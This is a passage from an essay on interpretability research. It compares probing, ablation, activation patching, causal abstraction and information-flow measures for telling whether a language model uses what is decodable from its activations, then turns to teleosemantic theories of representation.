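The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing 738 of 768 directions at random did nearly as much harm as removing the chosen ones, and exactly as much when the word was hidden. Phrase boundaries also mattered in some conditions. With the word hidden, removing the ends of phrases from the final layer lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers also did harm. The result in the table therefore applies only to the last step of the network on one version of the task.

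The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so if the output doesn't change, the model may still be using information the method missed. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so the later layers could largely rebuild the information. Harding adds that the method isn't guaranteed to leave other properties intact. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the correct labels back and retraining the last step, which restored accuracy at predicting words for every property except grammatical relations. However, the retrained step might also have learned to compensate for other damage.

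### Decodable but inert, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between decodability and causality. They trained a vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid, and it did so perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and treats each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the model computes its answer from that token.

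In one experiment, the source image contained shapes A and B and the target image only A. Huang and Chang patched A's token, copying its activation from the source to the target. In the middle layers this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in the same place in both images, so A's token was already influencing the count of the whole image. Linear probes found little information about the count in such tokens in those layers. In the final layers the probes were over 90% accurate on them, but patching them no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

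Part of this follows from the design, because only the CLS token can affect the answer after the last layer. The shapes' tokens have no effect there, whatever information they carry. It is more surprising that poorly decodable tokens changed the answer, but this may partly reflect the probes, which were linear, used one token at a time, and had 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers each. The tokens also seem to carry only a rough version of the count. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, patching the shape they shared raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The study used a single model and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that such mismatches can occur, but not how common they are.

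Bracket sequences allow a more detailed test, because one can compute every relevant property exactly. In a sequence like "([{}])", each closing bracket has to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict such sequences. They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they matched.

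A linear probe could estimate depth, the number of brackets currently open, with a correlation of 0.67. Removing the directions the probe used did not affect accuracy in the four harder versions of the task. The models relied on attention instead. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head put at least about 98% of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random one lowered it by 1.4.

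Sharma and colleagues summarise their result as showing that depth is decodable but unused, though an experiment in their appendix shows that the probe's directions help the model find the matching bracket. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing two lists of numbers, the query and the key, which it computes from the activations. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, nearly to zero. The probe was trained on the output of the last layer, and an ablation there may come after the model has used the directions.

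The main comparison is also between two different kinds of intervention. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction for the matching bracket from the activations, rather than blocking the connection, the effect was again much smaller. The models are tiny, and one of those trained from a different random start did the matching in its first layer instead.

### A truth probe split into features

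A direction found by a probe can also be a mixture of parts that the model uses and parts that it doesn't. A *sparse autoencoder* offers a way to take it apart. This is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. Training penalises using many features at once, so most of the fᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to something simpler than a single number in the activation does. The idea comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes.

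Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a dictionary of 16,384 features to a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B. The prompts told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly with "True" or "False". Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between the two answers. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists, and 22 of the top 200. They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

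| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |
| Features chosen by alignment and how strongly they were present | 17.6% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

With a larger set of 54 features high on both lists, 27% of the answers changed.

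The last row of the table doesn't fit the paper's title very well. The probe's direction does affect the answers, and features chosen using both the probe and their typical strength had almost as much effect as the whole direction. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which parts of its direction matter. It covers only one model, layer, dictionary and task, and the dictionary rebuilds the activations imperfectly.

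The model also may not have been using these features as information about truth. Of the 90 answers that an ablation changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False". If the ablation had removed information about whether statements are true, we would expect errors in both directions. The shift would be one-sided if the features simply made the model more inclined to answer "True".

Harding's control condition suggests a better design: checking that an ablation leaves other abilities intact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on models trained on both text and images in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations for text and for images, then removed that direction while the model worked on text alone. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following directions around a grid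 fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6. General damage would probably have hurt both tasks, and removing random directions didn't have this selective effect.

Two of the models use separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing the corresponding direction, or larger sets of directions, didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning, whereas removing the generation pathway's direction did. An ablation may therefore fail because of the direction chosen. Spatial information in the understanding pathway was entangled with the models' general abilities, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't remove it cleanly enough to test whether the models used it.

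### Measuring use without intervening

Neuroscientists have tried to measure, in bits, how much of the information present in neural activity is used. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, define *intersection information*, which is meant to be the part of a neural response's information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

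Their definition starts from *shared information*, the information about one variable that one could get from either of two others. In the notation of the film-review model, SI(B:{Z;R}) is the information about the printed label that one could get from either the verdict or R. To calculate it, consider every probability distribution that keeps the observed relation between B and Z and between B and R, and take the highest value of I(Z;R) − I(Z;R|B). Shared information isn't quite enough, because two unrelated variables can share information about a third. Pica and colleagues therefore also calculate the information about the verdict that R and the label share, and take the smaller figure:

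$$I_{II}(Z;R;B) = \min\{SI(B:\{Z;R\}),\ SI(Z:\{R;B\})\}$$

The result can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

Intersection information was measured for 299 neurons in rats that used their whiskers to tell textures apart. The precise timing of a neuron's spikes and their overall rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, 0.009 and 0.0085 bits on average. But the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and only 0.003 for rate, which suggests that the rats relied more on timing, a difference that measuring only the information about the texture would have missed.

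However, intersection information doesn't reveal that R has no effect on the label. R's intersection information is 0.416 bits, which is all of its mutual information with the label. Q's is 0.714 bits, so the measure ranks the two units correctly, but R's value is still over half of Q's. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a response that transmits the information from one that only correlates with it.

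They also say that a response with no intersection information can't contribute to performance. This is too strong for a single unit. The units for "bad" and "not" are informative about the verdict only together, so the unit for "bad" has no intersection information by itself. But a model that computes the verdict from both units would fall from 100% to 50% accuracy if that unit were always off.

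Pohl and colleagues therefore hold that informational quantities alone can't establish functionality, although they regard measures like intersection information as useful. As an example of stronger evidence, they cite experiments on monkeys in which researchers stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion. The monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction, although the stimulus hadn't changed.

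### Information flow under intervention

Their conclusion is right about quantities calculated from observations. But one can also calculate information from the results of an intervention. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) compares this to putting dye in a river. The dye doesn't occur there naturally, so any found downstream must have come from where someone poured it in. Similarly, if an experimenter sets a unit's value at random, that value is unrelated to everything that would normally influence it, so any information about it elsewhere must have come from the unit.

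Write p(b|do(r)) for the probability of the label b when someone sets R to r, and p(b|r) for its probability when someone merely observes that R is r. The *information flow* from R to B is

$$I(R \to B) = \sum_r p(r) \sum_b p(b\,|\,do(r)) \log_2 \frac{p(b\,|\,do(r))}{\sum_{r'} p(r')\,p(b\,|\,do(r'))}$$

If we replace do(r) with r throughout, this becomes the ordinary formula for mutual information. The only difference is where the probabilities come from.

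When R is on, the model prints "favourable" 86% of the time. When someone sets R at random, the model prints "favourable" 50% of the time whether R is on or off, so the flow from R to the label is 0 bits. The label copies Q however Q gets its value, so the flow from Q is 1 bit.

| Set at random | Measured | Mutual information when only observed | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Label | 0.416 bits | 0 bits |
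| Q | Label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Exclamation mark | R | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| R | Exclamation mark | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last two rows show that flow has a direction, unlike mutual information. Adding an exclamation mark to a review turns R on, but turning R on doesn't add one to the review.

Activation patching is already close to this. If a researcher replaces a unit's value with its value from a randomly chosen review, the mutual information between the new value and the label equals the information flow. Estimating that flow for whole activations would raise the same problems as estimating any mutual information between complicated variables, which is a good reason to count how often the answer changes instead.

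Observation can't replace the intervention, however much data one has. In an example from Ay and Polani, one of two units is on and the other is off, and they swap at every step. This could happen because each unit copies the other or because each reverses its own state. Both systems produce the same sequence forever. But if someone sets the units independently, each unit's next state depends on the other unit in the copying system and only on its own state in the reversing system. With a unit's own past held fixed, the information flow into it from the other unit is 1 bit in the copying system and 0 bits in the reversing system.

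The measured flow can depend heavily on what one holds fixed. In another example from the paper, two units copy the same random bit, and an output is on only if the two units differ. They never differ, so the output is off whatever the bit is, and the flow from the bit to the output is 0. If someone fixes one of the units, the output starts to depend on the bit, and the flow rises to 1 bit. The bit was already connected to the output, but its effects through the two units cancelled out.

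Information flow is one of several proposed measures of causal strength in bits. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that information flow violates natural requirements for such a measure, even in networks of at most three variables. It proposes disrupting the connection itself and measuring how much the overall probabilities change. Ay returned to the problem in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021), with a modified version of mutual information tied more closely to the channel in question. These researchers disagree about which causal quantity to calculate, but they all agree that ordinary mutual information may not reflect causation.

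The important contrast is between observing the model and intervening on it, and information theory can describe the results of both. Someone who wants to ground claims about representation in information can therefore accept the evidence from ablation and patching and still measure use in bits, but they can't rely on observational statistics alone.

Flow from a unit measures the unit's whole effect on the output, not only the information it contributes about some property. Q sends 1 bit to the label but carries only 0.714 bits about the verdict, because the label copies Q's errors too. We can also measure the flow from the verdict to the label, which is 0.714 bits, and see how it changes when we fix each unit. Fixing R leaves it at 0.714 bits and fixing Q reduces it to 0, so all the information about the verdict that reaches the label passes through Q. But the same is true of the wording,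 whose flow to the label is 1 bit and also falls to 0 when we fix Q.

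## What interventions leave undecided

Fixing Q shows that Q matters, but not whether Q represents the verdict or the wording. To get a more specific result, researchers can start with a complete hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows, then test whether interventions on the network have the predicted effects.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. A network implements an algorithm if setting the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the answer as setting the corresponding activations. An *alignment map* specifies the correspondence by converting an activation into another list of numbers of the same length and assigning some of those numbers to each variable. The map can also convert the list back into the activation.

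For example, in one task from psychology, a person sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (the variable M₁) and whether the second pair matches (M₂), then answers "yes" if M₁ and M₂ agree.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the algorithm on a base input, but gives one variable the value it would have on a source input. She then uses activation patching to make the same change in the network, replacing the activations assigned to that variable with their values on the source input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

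Suppose the first pair matches in the base input and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the first pair doesn't match. If M₁ takes its value from the source, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers "yes".

Now take a network with two units, one for each pair. Each unit is on when its pair matches, and the network answers "yes" when both units are in the same state. Copying the first unit's value from the source turns that unit off. Both units are then off, so the network answers "yes". The network agrees with the algorithm in every such test, so its IIA is 100%.

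A second network has the same first unit, but its second unit already holds the final answer, and the output copies that unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, so copying it from the source leaves the answer at "no". If each pair matches half the time, the source and the base have the same M₁ in half of the tests. The network agrees with the algorithm only in those tests, so its IIA for M₁ is 50%.

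A different alignment map raises this to 100%. The map takes M₁ from the first unit, as before, and sets M₂ to "match" if the two units agree:

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| The network's units on the base input | on | off |
| Translated into M₁ and M₂ | match | no match |
| M₁ replaced with its value from the source | no match | no match |
| Translated back into units | off | on |

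The second unit is now on, so the network answers "yes". The translation back changed the unit that controls the output, although the researcher meant to change only M₁. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar circuit and acknowledges that many people would deny that it follows the algorithm.

Researchers usually train the map to maximize IIA, a method called distributed alignment search. They typically allow only linear maps such as rotations, which mix the numbers in an activation without bending the space they lie in. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the matching task implemented the obvious algorithm after a rotation, but not when each variable had to correspond to its own group of neurons. No linear map would work for the second network above. Suppose two base inputs both have a matching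 first pair, but the second unit is on for one and off for the other, and both are patched from the same source. The second unit should keep its value in each if the source's first pair also matches, and the two values should swap if it doesn't. But with a linear map, the difference between the two patched activations is the same whatever the source is, so the patch can't do both.

### Any algorithm, any network

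Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%, under these conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
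- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation at that layer leads to that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The second condition is injectivity, so an activation determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

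The proof builds the map in two stages. The first relabels each activation that an actual input produces as a new list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the whole activation. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. An interchange intervention combines numbers from different inputs, say the first from the source and the rest from the base. No input produces that combination, so the first stage doesn't specify which activation it maps back to.

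The second stage starts from the combined list, which identifies every input that contributed to it. This is enough to work out the answer the algorithm would give. The map can then send the list to any unused activation that makes the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that activations giving that answer exist, and the proof shows that there are always enough unused ones to keep the map reversible. The network therefore agrees with the algorithm after every intervention, because the map was built using the algorithm's answers.

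Such a map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. On a version of the matching task, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a small network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, Juana. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was 100% at all four sizes when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every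 step, including before training. The untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the map must have supplied the ability they lacked.

Complex maps didn't always succeed. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, they found no good alignment for one. On the matching task, they also tried an algorithm that stores the first object itself, and the IIA stayed near 50%. A map trained on only 1,000 examples of that algorithm got over 99% of those examples right, so it could memorise a small set but not generalise to new inputs.

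Linear maps were more discriminating. On the names task, they came close to a perfect score only with the fully trained model, and their IIA during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to follow one of two algorithms for the same logic problem. In the second layer, where they had built in the algorithm, a linear map gave it a perfect score and the other algorithm only about 65 or 75%, depending on which one they had built in. A nonlinear map gave both nearly perfect scores. This is good evidence for limiting which maps are allowed, although they had built each algorithm into a fixed group of neurons, where a linear map can always find it.

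### Limits on the map

Powerful probes cause the same difficulty, because in an injective layer they can find any property that the input determines. An alignment map can also change the property and write the result back in whatever form the rest of the network responds to. Tests that use interventions therefore need limits on how the map writes to the layer as well as on how it reads from it.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. They recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with reason to think that a feature is linear can use linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed method for doing this. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their own results favour linear representations, but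 say they can't justify this formally.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep causal abstraction. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. A researcher could in principle use even a very contrived map to control the network, since the map specifies what to change to get each result. They therefore define implementation permissively, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

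They argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, she should also manage pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm didn't describe her ability. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

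One result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the training and test sentences used different names, nonlinear maps no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained Pythia model. With the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the linear one did fairly well. But the maps for untrained models did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the outcome depends on how different the new inputs are, and neither paper offers a rule for how different they should be.

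Generalisation also can't exclude the second network in the matching example. If its two units respond correctly to arrows, the contrived map will work for arrows too. Only a limit on the map can exclude it, and linearity is a reasonable first limit. Geiger and colleagues know of small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, but of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a variable stored that way. However, most researchers have looked only with linear methods, which weakens this evidence for linearity.

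*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva (2026), treats a good alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network follows an algorithm, because one network can match many algorithms and one algorithm can match many parts of a network. Sun and Toneva propose asking instead whether two networks share an algorithm. Their method alters parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour to make variants, then compares activations within and between the two sets of variants. On the names task, Pythia models of different sizes resembled one another by this measure, as did two sizes of GPT-2, but the average similarity between the two families was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method could save a lot of work, since an analysis of a small model might carry over to a large one. But it doesn't identify the shared algorithm,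 so it can't be used to interpret any activation.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Results can still mislead when researchers use only linear maps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patching along a single direction, which replaces an activation's score along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It shows that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

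Their toy network has three hidden units and copies a number x to its output. On input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it *disconnected*. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so they call it *dormant*. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

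Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activation changes like this:

$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output now exactly matches the output for the source, and the researcher never touched the third unit. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch passed part of that difference to the dormant unit, which affects the output. A researcher who judged only by the output would conclude that the network carries x along this direction.

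Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the names task. They trained a direction in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing, and patching along it still seemed to change which name the model favoured. They found the effect with facts too. Patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" can make a model favour Paris, and they showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it. They don't reject patching. On the names task, they also found a direction that did carry the information, in the running total to which every layer adds its output. They confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write to it and read from it.

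In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion, partly because of the evidence. In the layers in question, patching gave an IIA of at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far the patch narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer. By the standard that defenders of causal abstraction use, the search had failed to find anything.

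Wu and colleagues also object that the check for illusions can reject a good direction. In this check, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that can't affect later layers, patch along what remains, and suspect an illusion if the effect is much smaller. Wu and colleagues apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is a good direction. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

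That result depends on scaling. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and the remaining part is shorter. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the good direction passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the good one. So the check doesn't separate the two directions in this network either way, and Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't reliable in general.

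The deeper disagreement is about how to describe the network. One can split the activation (x, 0, x) into three parts: x/2 times (1, 1, 0), x/2 times (1, −1, 0), and x times (0, 0, 1). They contribute x, −x and x to the output, respectively. In this description, the "dormant" direction carries x all along and another direction cancels it. Wu and colleagues consider this a legitimate second account of how the network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues accept that it is possible in principle, but find it implausible that real models would contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every layer between two communicating components.

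Both sides agree on how every patch affects the output, so more patching of the same kind can't settle which description is right. The simpler account, in which only the third unit carries x, seems better for most purposes, but that is a judgement about explanation, not a measurement.

### Activations that no input produces

In the toy network, the second unit is 0 for every input, so the patched activation (3, 2, 1) never occurs in normal use. The proof by Sutter and colleagues also relies on such activations. Wu and colleagues call the set of activations that real inputs can produce the *data-induced submanifold*. They argue that anyone who wants to know how a network computes should study variation within this set.

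An intervention that goes outside this set can reveal a connection that has no effect when the model runs normally. Suppose we change the film-review model so that it prints "favourable" when R is above 1.5 and otherwise copies Q. R is always 0 or 1, so it still has no influence on any label. But if a researcher steers the model by adding 1 to R, every review with an exclamation mark gets a favourable label. This is strong evidence that R can affect the label, but no evidence that it does so without steering.

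Pushing activations outside their normal range can also break a model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) describes replacing the activation at the first token of a prompt. In many language models, that activation is unusually large whatever the text, and replacing it disrupted attention for the rest of the output. From the output alone, a researcher could have mistaken this for the loss of important information.

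Replacing a whole layer with its activation from another input avoids the problem, but usually can't isolate one property. Narrower patches isolate more, but they mix parts of different activations and may create a combination that no input produces. Even the good patch in the toy network, which copies only the third unit, gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third units are always equal in normal use. Researchers can't always avoid such combinations, but they can check how far a patched activation is from natural ones and give less weight to effects that appear only when that distance is large.

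### Effects without a settled content

Even if an intervention stays within the normal range and uses a simple map, it shows what a state does, which may not determine what the state is about. Cárdenas Piepereit's main experiment is an example. He trained a small network to translate one language model's activations into those of another. The first model read a question, and he inserted its translated activation into the second model, which had not seen the question, while the second model continued the prompt "Answer:". He checked whether the second model's text was closer to that question than to any of 19 others, as measured by the model's own activations.

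With Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the receiver, the text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none when the inserted activation was for a different question. Two other pairs of models, both with Mistral-7B as the receiver, showed no effect. The positive result is modest, with a corrected p-value of 0.047 and a confidence interval from 10% to 40%.

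When the question was how many wheels a standard bicycle has, the second model wrote about how many legs animals have, and when it was the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that he transferred a vehicle and not a content: the inserted activation had a measurable effect, but nothing shows that it meant the same thing to the second model.

His caution is justified, but the examples don't show that no content got through. The activation may have conveyed "how many wheels a bicycle has", and the small model answered badly. It may have conveyed only "a question about counting parts", or "things that something moves on". Or it may have made certain words more likely without meaning anything to the second model. Each explanation fits the effect, and a larger sample would make the effect more certain without showing which explanation is right.

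Causal abstraction provides much more structure than a single effect, but it also needs some content to begin with. When Geiger and colleagues explain how M₂ could represent that two faces have the same expression, they assume that the algorithm's inputs already represent faces and its output an answer. Given those contents, M₂'s position between the inputs and the output does much to determine what it represents. If the inputs represented arrows instead, the same variable with the same causes and effects would represent that two arrows point the same way.

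Suppose one researcher claims that the film-review model judges whether a review is favourable and prints its judgement, while another claims that it detects a kind of wording and prints the label that usually goes with it. Both align their algorithm's only variable with Q, and both get an IIA of 100%, because the test depends on the variable's values and not on its name. The two claims imply different error rates for Q, which is wrong for 5% of reviews if it is about the verdict and for none if it is about the wording.

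## Function, and the possibility of error

Correlations and interventions don't settle whether Q represents the verdict or the wording, so we need another way to decide which outcomes count as errors. Many philosophers look to Q's *function*, meaning what Q is for. A heart is for pumping blood, so a heart that stops has failed, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. Philosophers call theories that explain content by function *teleosemantic*.

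### Senders, receivers and tasks

Ruth Millikan developed one of the best-known teleosemantic theories. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, describes its basic model, in which a sender and a receiver share a goal. Whether the receiver's act achieves the goal depends on some state of the world. The sender produces a signal that tends to occur with that state, and the receiver does better by acting on the signal than by ignoring it. The signal's content is whatever must be true for the act it guides to succeed.

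A honeybee's waggle dance sends other bees to a place, and their trip succeeds only if there is food there. So the dance means that the place has food, and it is false if the food has gone. The same reasoning applies to the predator that confuses bees with droneflies. Leaving an insect alone protects the predator if the insect can sting and wastes a meal if it can't. The predator's state therefore means something like "dangerous insect", even if droneflies trigger it more often than bees do.

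In a neural network, training can play the part of natural selection. Suppose developers trained the film-review model on reviews whose verdicts they knew, adjusting the weights until most of the printed labels were right. The part that computes Q is the sender and the output unit is the receiver. When Q is on, the model prints "favourable", which succeeds only if the review is favourable. Q therefore represents the verdict, and misrepresents it in 5% of reviews. R has no receiver, so it represents nothing, however much information it carries. If the developers had instead trained the model to detect enthusiastic wording and ended up with the same weights, Q would represent the wording and would never be wrong.

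Nicholas Shea's theory, which Harding summarises, starts from the whole system's *task functions*, the outcomes that it produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. A state's content is the correlation that directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Q correlates more strongly with the wording than with the verdict, but the wording helps the model print correct labels only because it correlates with the verdict. Shea's theory therefore favours the verdict as Q's content.

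One might object that Q's content doesn't explain the output, since the output unit responds to Q being on and would respond in the same way whatever Q was about. *Quantifying information in structural representations* (Mann, 2025) describes a common reply, which uses a distinction of Fred Dretske's. The model printed "favourable" just now because Q was on, but Q controls the label because its information about the verdict made the labels right more often during training. Content therefore explains why the behaviour succeeds and, through that success, why the system came to behave that way.

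### Correcting the state

Harding proposes an experimental test for misrepresentation. A state that misrepresents a property carries information about it in general, but the rest of the model uses that information incorrectly in a particular case. If the state carried no such information, it wouldn't represent the property at all. When misrepresentation is the cause of an error, correcting the state should improve the output.

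To define a correction, let p be the true probabilities of the labels for an input. An intervention a moves the activation h towards the truth if, for every successful probe g that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the model,

$$D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,g(a(h))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,g(h)\big)$$

When one label is certainly true, this divergence equals the probe's loss on that label. The intervention must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged, as in Harding's test for use. The activation misrepresents the property if such a correction improves the model's output.

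Harding's example is a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If she is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. Researchers can approximate this correction by changing the activation in small steps that lower a probe's loss on the true label. Activation patching is less suitable, because the model may have misrepresented the source input too.

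In 1,000 film reviews, Q differs from the true verdict about 50 times. Setting Q to the true verdict in those cases raises the number of correct labels from 950 to 1,000, so by this test Q misrepresented the verdict 50 times. R differs from the true verdict 100 times, but correcting it changes no labels, so by the same test R never misrepresented the verdict.

Because Q is a single unit, changing it also changes what a probe would read from it about the wording, so the intervention can't strictly leave other properties alone. Whether the output improves also depends on the task. If the model's job were to label the wording, all 1,000 labels would have been right to begin with, and the same 50 changes would leave only 950 right. Harding builds the task into the set-up, as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. We can therefore use the criterion to test a claim about error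 once we know the function, but not to find out what the function is.

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman rejects any such tie between representation and success. If you hold a map of Toronto the wrong way round, you will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. A map that is right only about the highways will work perfectly well for a driver who stays on them. Yetman requires only that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, and that the state plays a mechanistic role in robust behaviour related to the feature, whether that behaviour succeeds or fails. He also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because a map should help explain a journey between any two points in the city.

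The film-review model shows why the objection is serious. Suppose someone rewires the output unit to print the opposite of Q. The 50 reviews on which Q is mistaken now get the right label, and correcting Q would make those labels wrong. By Harding's criterion Q no longer misrepresents these reviews, although Q itself hasn't changed. A defender of Millikan can reply that Q got its function from training and keeps it when someone breaks the receiver, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, the map's makers meant people to hold it the right way round. This reply seems right, but it means that an experiment on the model as it is now can lead us to the wrong conclusion about whether Q is in error. Yetman's conditions avoid the problem by leaving error out. They imply that Q represents the verdict, but not which of its two states stands for "favourable".

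### Signals, cues and a shared code

Biologists distinguish *signals*, which evolved to inform a receiver, from *cues*, which a receiver merely exploits. The waggle dance is a signal, while the position of the sun, which bees use to navigate, is a cue because the sun isn't there to guide them. Mann agrees that mutual information doesn't distinguish the two, but he denies that communication theory, the branch of engineering for which Shannon invented the measure, has the same limitation.

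His evidence is that the main theorems assume a sender that can adapt its code to the receiver's needs, so they do not apply to the sun. One theorem gives the accuracy a receiver can achieve over a noisy channel if the sender uses a suitable code. Another gives the fewest bits needed if the receiver can tolerate some errors. A theorem by John Kelly, by contrast, takes the information as fixed and limits what a receiver can gain from it, so it also applies to cues. Suppose a gambler can see R and bet on verdicts at even odds. Her best strategy is to stake 80% of her money each time on the verdict that R makes more likely. In the long run, her money grows at a rate of 0.531 doublings per bet, which equals the mutual information between R and the verdict. R is a valuable cue for her, although nobody designed it to inform her and the model itself does not use it.

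Mann also takes Shannon's remark that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem to be about the messages people hand in to be sent, which may be poetry or gibberish. On this reading, the signals on the wire do have content, because the receiver has to reconstruct the message from them. In Morse code, a single dot stands for the letter E. If a sender reports coin tosses with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then 101 means heads, tails, heads, and it is false if the second toss was heads. If Mann is right, philosophers who quote Shannon to show that his theory ignores the content of signals have confused the signals with the messages.

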